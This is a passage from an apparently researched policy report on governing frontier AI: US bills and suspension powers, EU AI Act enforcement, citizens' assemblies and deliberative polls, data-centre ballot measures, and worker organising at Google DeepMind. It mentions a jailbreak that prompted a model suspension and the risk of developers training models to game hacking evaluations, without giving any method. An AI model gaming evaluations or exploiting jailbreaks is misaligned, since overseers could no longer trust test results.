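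| Frontier Act | The Commerce secretary | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary one for a provisional order | 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding; a hearing, then federal courts | Developers publish safety frameworks, model reports and redacted audits; Congress receives every order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | The system can cause catastrophic harm | Fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Developers keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems |

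The Frontier Act and Anthropic's draft define a catastrophe in nearly the same way, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Under the Frontier Act, a model can be taken offline while the secretary and the company dispute the order, which the secretary has to justify at a hearing. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until the department has convinced a judge. Waiting for a court could be disastrous if the danger is real, but an official who wanted to punish a company could use a provisional order to cost it several weeks of sales before anyone overturned it.

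### The order against Fable 5 as a test case

The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows what these clauses would change. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could only have recommended changes. Anthropic would have had to publish the findings and its response, but could have kept selling the models. Under Anthropic's own draft, the Commerce Department would have needed to show a judge that the flaws Amazon's researchers found pointed to an imminent catastrophe, which it probably could not have done on the public evidence.

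Under the Frontier Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have acted that evening if he had made a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The Act's 45-day limit on provisional orders would not have helped Anthropic, because the real order lasted 18 days. But Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. He would also have had to state his reasons and his conditions for lifting the order, and send the order to Congress. Meeting those duties would have answered most of the questions that House members were still asking a week later.

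An official might avoid these duties by citing a different power. The Frontier Act would be the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's letter cited emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, wrote that the draft would not replace export controls (statement reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The Center for American Progress would require disclosure and access to the courts for any restriction on a model, "regardless of the authority used". That wording would cover another letter like Lutnick's, as well as restrictions on open-weight models.

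### Where the bills stand

None of this is law. The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Senators were negotiating a separate draft that month that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

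Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Democrats take control of both houses in January. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

This slowness is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI governed by statute. In his June essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Until Congress acts, the practical alternative to the White House's secret framework is no federal review. But the White House could publish the framework without a statute, so Congress's delay doesn't justify keeping it secret.

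### Published thresholds

The EU has already passed a law of this general type. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office suspects a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The office can require access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code, but it must give reasons.

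Under Article 93, the Commission can go beyond seeking access to a model and ask its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

A developer can also find out in advance whether the EU's strictest duties will apply. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whereas the American threshold is classified. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission publishes a list of the models it has designated as posing a systemic risk.

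The US government has a plausible reason for some of this secrecy. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to score well on them, and attackers might learn which abilities to look for. That justifies hiding the test questions, but it doesn't explain why a company shouldn't know what score brings its model under review or how to dispute the result. The EU's AI Office must also protect the confidential material it collects, but the rules for collecting it are public.

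Published thresholds can go out of date. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and it lets an official raise that number but not lower it. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold and remain uncovered until Congress amended the law. The EU avoided this problem by letting the Commission change its threshold and classify models that fall below it.

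### Whether the companies are writing their own rules

Amodei's proposals have had a poor reception outside his company, as Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI czar, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees. Critics who apply it to AI laws often suspect that large labs want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

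Many safety advocates make almost the opposite complaint, that the labs' proposals would be too easy on the labs. Both complaints could be right, because a rule that costs a rich company very little can still be a heavy burden for a newcomer. Khan warns that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint could work as a "tollbooth" for any startup that tries to reach the frontier. That depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and the blueprint doesn't settle either question.

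The Frontier Act partly answers Sacks's charge. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous outside assessment, so the heaviest duties would fall on the largest companies. Amodei's waiting period would also be a poor way to protect a leading lab, because it would slow whichever company had the strongest model while competitors could keep working and catch up.

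Anthropic can also say that it has imposed some of these burdens on itself. It delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and adopted its own waiting period, though that period is 14 days, much shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the training delay at six weeks or more and notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently didn't think the delay would cripple the company.

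Khan's more serious criticism is that OpenAI's blueprint would give companies duties that nobody yet knows how to measure. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how close AI is to improving itself without human help, or how likely people are to lose control of it. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods for measuring both with the companies, which would then be helping to design the tests they have to take. Each company would also write its own safety framework and choose what to redact from its reports. An auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether the redactions were justified.

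Khan also worries about timing. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, such as California's SB 53, which is already in force. If Congress overrode those laws before CAISI had working tests, there would be a period with neither. OpenAI answers that CAISI should take on duties gradually, and that the states should give way once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. This could prevent a gap only if "in place" means that CAISI can run the framework, not just that Congress has passed it. The Frontier Act raises a similar question because it is aimed at the same state laws but gives large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks.

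Anthropic's draft drew angrier criticism, partly because people expected more from a company known for its concern about safety. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence, and labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim points out that the department could never set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. However, he considers the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research better than those in the Frontier Act.

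Cimino replied that congressional offices had asked to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out newer proposals the company was still working on. He said the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws. He argued that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar can't be "so high that the power never gets used".

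Mowshowitz thinks an official should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI accidents would be irreversible. He adds that the government might see inside a lab only through an evaluator the lab picked. After the Pentagon's designation and Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary orders. A fast hearing and a strict time limit would address that fear without making the government wait for a judge, so the Frontier Act's procedure seems the better compromise.

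The Frontier Act would also regulate evaluators more strictly. They would need a licence and have to show that they were independent of the AI industry. They could lose the licence if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless they had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored their advice. But the developer would still hire them, and they would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That judgement is partly technical, but it also depends on how much danger society should accept, which an audit firm has no special authority to decide.

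A law isn't captured merely because a company suggested it. Legislators routinely take drafts from industry, and few people outside the labs know enough to write technical rules for frontier models. Khan says Congress needs its own capacity to develop policy, so that it does more than ratify what companies send it. She also suggests that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, government staff might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private firms.

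### What is left for the public and employees

Under these proposals, the public would gain information and some chance to comment. The Frontier Act requires the Commerce Department to make rules through the usual notice-and-comment procedure, so anyone could read a draft rule and object to it. Officials would have to consider serious objections, but this is only consultation on Arnstein's ladder. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, could ask for safety reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day from developers that broke the rules.

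However, people would lose some of their influence through state government. California's legislature passed SB 53, and the Frontier Act would stop states from adding similar obligations. Anthropic's leaked draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's blueprint would still let states pass laws on other subjects, including youth protection and electricity, so residents could still press their state over the effects of data centres.

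Employees would be protected when they report risks, but they would gain no power over decisions. OpenAI's blueprint would bar retaliation against staff who report credible concerns about severe risks to managers, regulators or other suitable authorities. It doesn't mention reports to the press. Khan notes that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", so an engineer would have to guess whether a particular worry qualified. Cimino says Anthropic's draft leaves state whistleblower laws unchanged.

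Staff reports would matter most before a release, when outsiders know least. Anthropic was using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it, according to Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. OpenAI's compulsory evaluation would come before public release, so it might not catch such a model in its first weeks of internal use. Periodic outside assessments would, however, look at how labs use their models. The Frontier Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, but that depends on someone inside the company recognising the risk and being willing to report it.

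## The case for a direct say by the public, and what trials of it have shown

The Frontier Act would have licensed evaluators judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its dangers. Advocates of direct participation want ordinary residents to make that judgement, usually in a group chosen by lot.

### Why ask the public directly

Much of the case rests on who bears the risk. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, patients would suffer even though they had never dealt with the model's maker. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who designs citizens' assemblies, thinks experts routinely forget such people. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act. Landemore objects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the statement mentions society only as a beneficiary.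 Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* adds that the public should have a say because it supplied the information from which companies build AI. That seems a better reason to share the profits with the public than to give it a say in decisions.

People who bear a risk have a claim to be heard, but that doesn't settle how they should be heard or who should be included. People who would go without a useful model also lose something, and most of the people an American model affects live outside the United States.

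Advocates also argue that many of the disputed questions are about values. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, says in *AI governance* that company owners, workers, experts and politicians can't resolve such political dilemmas alone. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised the technical question of whether an autonomous weapon can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer. It also raised the question of whether even a reliable weapon should be allowed to kill without a human decision, which is about values, so an engineer's answer deserves no more weight than a nurse's.

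Elections collect these judgements poorly because a voter has to choose one candidate for taxes, healthcare, AI and everything else. They are also infrequent, and the order against Fable 5 began and ended between them. But an AI issue that voters see around them can decide an election. Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign in Ohio and won in November. His victory is still little guide to when Ohioans think a company should withhold a model. Pollsters can ask that directly, but Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of how people might judge particular proposals. Most respondents have also had no reason to think about the question before being asked.

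This is a case for giving legislators better information about what the public wants. Letting an assembly overrule them would need a further argument, because voters can remove a legislator but not a resident picked at random.

### Questions that suit an assembly

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four jobs that people tend to lump together. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to spread. They can't choose the response to an emergency, but they can help set limits on how officials respond.

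An assembly would therefore have been useless on the evening of 12 June, when the Commerce Department had to decide what Amazon's jailbreak meant. But a group of residents could have considered months earlier how serious a danger must be before the government cuts off every customer, and how long officials may keep a model offline without publishing their reasons. The same group could have met again in July to judge whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had kept within those limits. (How it could do so when some of the evidence is classified is a separate problem, discussed later.)

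Similarly, an assembly could consider a general ban on military use but not a particular operation. The pace of development is perhaps the most suitable subject, because it depends on how people weigh benefits against dangers and doesn't require an answer overnight. Landemore (2026), writing with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly on this question, independent of both labs and governments.

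A standing body could act faster than one that has to be recruited from scratch. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 people from across the United States who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three AI constitutions, documents setting out the principles a company trains its model to follow, from a pool drafted by labs and others. Choosing among finished texts is easier than writing one, but whoever supplies the texts would have a lot of influence.

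### How the methods work

To set up a citizens' assembly, organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen addresses and ask who would take part. They then draw lots among the volunteers, adjusting the odds so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and sometimes politics. Members spend several days hearing and questioning experts, working in small groups with a facilitator, and drafting a list of recommendations in their own words. They finish by voting on the text.

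A deliberative poll, a method developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University, produces statistics instead. A representative sample of several hundred people answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material that people with different views have checked for balance, discusses it in small groups and puts questions to experts. Then everyone answers the questionnaire again. The results show what people think after learning about the subject and how much their opinions have changed. Researchers may also survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, in case opinions changed because of something in the news. Participants can answer only the questions that the organisers wrote.

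Online opinion mapping works without meetings. In Polis, the best-known tool, an organiser posts a topic and a few short statements about it. Participants agree, disagree or pass on each statement and can add their own, but they cannot reply to one another, which limits quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike and then looks for statements that have support in every group. This produces a map of where opinion divides and a list of points on which otherwise opposed people agree. Thousands can take part at low cost, but nobody has to hear any evidence, and if the organiser just publishes a link, the participants are self-selected.

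### What the trials produced

The EPFL AI Center, part of the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 addresses, 734 people completed a survey, and 177 of those were willing to give up four days. The organisers drew 40 members from these volunteers.

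The members heard from researchers and two national politicians on the first weekend and identified eight groups of issues. On the second weekend they reduced these to five and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical compliance. They also wanted limits on AI systems' power to decide on their own. No public authority had promised to respond. The organisers call the results "a working basis" for academic, institutional and political debate.

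Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly in spring 2026 that had more direct access to the people in charge. Two county council members had sponsored a resolution supporting it after local reporting showed that city governments in the state were using ChatGPT for emails and speeches. The assembly had 29 members according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, but 40 according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The members met for three weekends to discuss how the county itself should use AI, and each received $500.

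Thirty-five recommendations won the 80% of the vote needed to pass. Members wanted staff to disclose when they had used AI to answer a resident's email, humans to make all final decisions, and a new board of experts, residents and employees to oversee the county's systems. Council members said they would consider putting the recommendations into law. *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that the council formally recognised the assembly's work in July. This recognition did not amount to adopting the recommendations.

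AI companies have mostly preferred deliberative polls. In November 2025 Stanford ran one with 503 people from the United States and India on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

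These findings are useful to a product designer. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents them as a way for companies to learn what people expect, and does not commit Meta to changing anything. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, Meta had already sponsored larger exercises with Stanford, including one with more than 6,300 people in 32 countries on bullying in virtual reality and one with 1,545 people in four countries on generative AI.

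In October 2025, Stanford also asked 202 people across the country and 52 in Colorado to deliberate on Colorado's AI act, and compared them with control groups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* explains that the act regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI, so this exercise did not cover frontier models either.

### What became of the 2023 experiments

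Anthropic and OpenAI both tried public input in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Using the Polis platform, participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, reworded the most popular statements as principles for a constitution, and trained a small model on it. About half of this constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and showed less social bias. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate.

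The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respecting disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model itself. Anthropic had also used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in a single week in 2025, mainly about how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. This was impressive customer research, but the users had no part in drafting the constitution.

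OpenAI gave ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 that applied, $100,000 each to build ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Tang that the company was considering how far "a broader group of people" could settle questions of AI policy, according to a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

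She is right about the scale, but OpenAI did act on the idea. In 2024 it set up a small team to continue the work. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages that respondents disagreed with, though it decided for itself which changes to accept.

The table grades these exercises on Arnstein's ladder.

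| Exercise | Participants | Output | What the organisers or officials did with it | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles and a research model | Anthropic added one principle to Claude 3 | Consultation |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | Ten teams and the people they recruited | Prototype methods | OpenAI set up a team, later surveyed the public and revised some text | Consultation |
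| French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 residents | 20 proposals | The organisers published them for debate | Consultation |
| Stanford's forum on agents, 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Survey results | The companies received them | Consultation |
| Snohomish County, 2026 | 29 residents | 35 recommendations | The council recognised the work and said it would consider them | Consultation |

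Anthropic's experiment came closest to a higher rung of the ladder, because the public's principles determined how a model behaved, but Anthropic built that model for research and never sold it. In Snohomish, the proposed oversight board could move residents up the ladder. Their role would count as placation if the board only advised the county, and as partnership if the county needed the board's agreement before using a system.

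None of these exercises asked participants whether a company should release a particular frontier model or whether an army should use one. The closest were the Swiss members' call to limit autonomous decisions and the Snohomish members' review of the county's licence plate cameras and other tools. The exercises are therefore good evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly and agree on recommendations, but not that an assembly could handle a dispute like the one over Mythos, with a company's revenue and a national security claim at stake.

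### Whom people want in charge

In the survey that accompanied the Swiss assembly, 31% of respondents, the largest share, said the Swiss government should have the main responsibility for governing AI. Another 17% chose independent bodies such as NGOs and expert committees. Only 6% chose technology companies, fewer than chose the EU or international organisations, and 27% said they didn't know. The published results include no figure for a body of citizens.

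Respondents were similarly suspicious of the companies when asked whom they trusted to develop and use AI responsibly. Only 10% trusted technology companies, compared with 42% for Swiss public authorities and 57% for universities and research institutes. These figures should be read with caution, because only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and they were replying to a university. Swiss attitudes to government may also differ from those in other countries.

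Still, these answers suggest that people can distrust AI companies without wanting direct democracy. Seven in ten respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI development strictly, which a legislature could do without an assembly. The survey supports the case for published law at least as well as the case for a direct say.

### Binding votes on data centres

In the United States, residents have had a direct say on only one part of the AI industry, its data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026) counts 27 restrictive measures that passed, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums (*Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota,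 where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

Nine of the 41 measures were only advisory. The rest gave residents far more power than any of the trials had. Ohio had 21 of the measures, and several towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. In Grove City, also in Ohio, developers now need voters' approval for any project that covers more than 50 acres or uses more than 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. On Arnstein's ladder this is delegated power, since officials can't disregard the result.

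But this power covers only land, water and electricity, and gives residents no say over the models themselves. Refusals in enough places would make computing power more expensive and might slow down every lab, whether careful or reckless. They would also hold up data centres that have nothing to do with frontier models.

Voters weren't necessarily passing judgement on AI either. Trapnell lists their worries as water, electricity, noise and land. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day could sensibly vote against a noisy data centre nearby. The measures do show that residents will turn out and decide when a vote has consequences. But they didn't require anyone to hear the other side first,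 and people elsewhere who would have benefited from a data centre had no vote.

### Expertise and representativeness

Critics of assemblies doubt that people can learn enough in a few weekends. Some members in Snohomish arrived without knowing what a large language model was, while others worked with AI professionally. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit of 5%. Neither figure makes sense for every system, because a mistake in a 911 call is much worse than a clumsy translation. A technical adviser could have helped them set different limits for different uses, but it would still have been up to the residents to decide how many mistakes to tolerate in each.

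What members learn depends on whom the organisers invite. Snohomish's members heard from professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from county staff. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, and some members complained that they couldn't question the people whose work they were making rules for. Facilitators also steered discussion away from the environmental effects of data centres because the county had asked about its own use of AI. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix.

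In Switzerland, members said they viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning. This may be only because they had learned more about it, but one of their main teachers was a professor from the AI centre that hosted them, and without a control group nobody can tell how much his presentation affected their views. The members rated the organisers as highly neutral.

Random selection is also less representative than it sounds. Only 2.5% of the Swiss households that received a letter produced a volunteer. The organisers corrected for some of the resulting bias. People with a university-level education made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and 38% of the final group, while those on the political right made up 11%, 7% and 8%. Weighting cannot correct for any difference in attitudes to AI between people who give up two weekends to discuss it and those who don't.

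Another problem with small groups is that one person can change the result. In Snohomish, a proposal that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace whole departments or job types, failed with 79% of the vote, one point below the threshold. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have carried it. A council should probably treat it as having much the same support as the recommendations that passed. The organisers made this easier by also publishing proposals that received more than half the vote.

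But the existing alternatives are not very representative either. Mackey Guenther, a facilitator in Snohomish who used to collect public comments for a nearby city, told KNKX that such exercises attract older, retired homeowners and miss younger working families. The White House discussed its secret framework for reviewing models with a handful of companies. Forty people chosen by lot are a great improvement, even if they don't exactly mirror the country.

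### Sponsors and the duty to respond

A company that pays for an exercise usually influences the questions put to participants. The companies behind Stanford's forum wanted to know which tasks people would give to agents and with what safeguards, and both questions assume the agents are coming. Outside groups vetted the briefing material for balance, and the findings may well be accurate. But a balanced briefing can't make up for a question that was never asked, such as whether a company should delay an agent until someone independent has tested it.

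Organisers other than companies can also have a stake in the outcome. An AI research centre at EPFL hosted the Swiss assembly, which recommended long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. Members may have been convinced on the merits, since the survey respondents also trusted universities most, but a government would be right to discount that proposal a little. It would be better to have an organiser with no stake in the outcome and to let members add subjects to the agenda.

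Landemore wants a global assembly, but it would take years. She proposes that AI companies begin by having their chatbots ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should and should never do, and draft a global constitution from the answers. Online discussions between people, and later national and global assemblies, would then correct the draft. She acknowledges that the sample would be unrepresentative, and cites an investigation by The Economist which found that 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries. The companies would also be asking their own customers about their own products and using those products to summarise the replies. If the later stages never took place, the companies could still claim public approval.

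The most damaging objection is that nobody has to act on the results. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning, based on experience in the United States and Singapore, that online platforms can attract participants without giving them real influence unless an institution commits itself. An assembly also breaks up once it has reported, so it can't press for an answer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues for paying more attention to lasting democratic publics than to temporary groups of this kind. Parties, unions and campaign groups last longer than an assembly, though they are less representative.

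A politician's promise to act on the public's proposals does not guarantee that they will be adopted. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of a citizens' convention "without filter". The convention's 150 members produced 149 proposals in 2020, and Macron immediately rejected three of them. The 2021 climate law weakened or left out many of the others.

Ireland did better by connecting its assembly to a vote. In 2017 the assembly recommended changing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee examined the recommendation, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 two-thirds of voters chose to remove the ban. The assembly's members had time to study the subject before the whole electorate decided. The United States has no national referendum, so an American assembly on autonomous weapons or model releases would need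 another way to connect its work to a vote, such as a law requiring Congress to hold a recorded vote on the assembly's recommendations by a fixed date.

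## The case for a say by workers, and what workers at AI labs have achieved

A citizens' assembly disbands after it reports, but a union can keep pressing for an answer, and its members can stop work if they don't get one. Two groups of workers want a say over AI. One is the engineers and researchers who build frontier models. The other is much larger and includes anyone whose job the models may change or eliminate, from truck drivers to nurses.

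### Why each group claims a say

People who build a model learn about its faults before anyone else. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, argues that AI regulation can't succeed unless workers are free to speak, because they see the technology change first. Steinhorn (2026) reports her argument in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* and adds that the lab's researchers are unusually hard to replace. DeepMind has had no layoffs for years, and its managers worry about people leaving.

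Alexander Turner, another researcher who left the lab in 2026, thinks very few people have this power. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but might listen if about ten of its stars were ready to leave. If he is right, a union of a thousand people has less power than its size suggests, unless some of the stars join.

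Workers at AI labs also have a claim based on conscience. Someone who thinks a project will help kill civilians has a reason not to work on it, whether or not colleagues agree. That justifies letting the person step aside, but it doesn't show that they should be able to stop the project. Lab employees are well paid, often own shares in their employer and are no more accountable to voters than its managers are. Their claim to decide a country's military policy is much weaker than their claim to refuse work and to warn, which is strong.

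Workers in other industries base their case for a say on how AI affects them. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute published a brief with a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs and what protection they need. A nurse, for example, knows whether a scheduling program leaves a ward short of staff at night. This knowledge is about how employers use AI, so it supports giving workers a say over that use more than over whether a lab should release a model.

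Some people belong to both groups. On 16 July 2026, nearly 100 Google employees rallied outside the company's headquarters in California to protest layoffs and the shift to AI. They delivered a petition with more than 4,500 signatures asking Google to offer voluntary departures before dismissing anyone and to guarantee severance, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). It had about seven times as many signatures as Google employees had gathered in April against a classified military contract.

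### What workers are asking for

Most proposals for the second group rely on collective bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute says unions have already used it to win limits on surveillance and protection against job losses. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI and must tell them when they give them AI-generated material. The studios kept the right to use AI themselves.

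The institute wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would fine employers for retaliating against union supporters and make it easier for a new union to get a first contract. The bill would help workers who want a union, but most Americans don't have one. Steinhorn notes that only 3.7% of workers in computing and mathematical occupations belong to a union.

On a sectoral standards board, representatives of workers, employers and usually the public set minimum standards for a whole industry, so that workers without a union are covered too. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, made the case for these boards in November 2026. California created one for fast food in 2023, with power to raise the industry's minimum wage and propose rules on working conditions. A similar board could require every hospital or warehouse in a state to give notice before using AI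 to monitor staff. It would be less useful against a frontier lab, because the main disputes there are about customers and releases, which are hard to settle with industry-wide minimum standards.

Lab employees also want a right to refuse particular projects. British law lets doctors and nurses refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in abortions, except where the patient's life or health is in grave danger, and the hospital finds someone else. A similar right at an AI lab would protect an engineer's conscience and career, but it would stop a project only if so many people refused that the lab could not staff it.

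### The Lucas Plan

Fifty years ago, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, went further than refusal and designed their own alternatives. The company made components for military and civil aircraft, and about half its business was military. As it cut jobs in the early 1970s, shop stewards from its factories formed a joint committee across its many unions. After meeting Tony Benn, the industry secretary, in 1974, they began to draw up a plan for work that would save the jobs.

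The stewards first wrote to about 180 outside experts and institutions and got only a handful of useful replies, so they sent questionnaires to their own members. In January 1976 they published a plan for about 150 products that Lucas's staff could make with their existing skills and equipment. These included kidney machines, heat pumps, wind turbines and a vehicle that could run on roads and rails.

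Management rejected the plan and insisted on its right to decide what the company made. The Labour government didn't overrule management. National union leaders gave little help, partly because the stewards' committee cut across the unions' own structures. In 1981 Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, an engineer and one of the plan's leaders. Heat pumps and wind turbines later became large industries, which suggests the workers had good ideas. But nobody knows whether Lucas could have sold these products profitably in 1976.

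Turner tried something similar at Google in 2026. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight arrangements for military work. Specialists in military and surveillance law praised the proposal, and he sent it to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff. By Turner's account, nothing more happened before Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Like the Lucas stewards, he had shown that an alternative existed, but nobody at the company had to negotiate with him.

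### The campaign at Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly after promising that the lab's technology would not be used for military purposes. Ten years later, nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter urging it to end its contracts with military organisations, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. They were particularly concerned about Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military.

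In February 2025, Google dropped a public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Staff began organising a union that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked the company not to sign a classified agreement with the Pentagon, but Google signed it. They also wanted Google to disclose its existing defence contracts and create a standing ethics board with employees on it. Quartz (2026) reported that over 18 senior staff, some of them vice presidents, signed the request.

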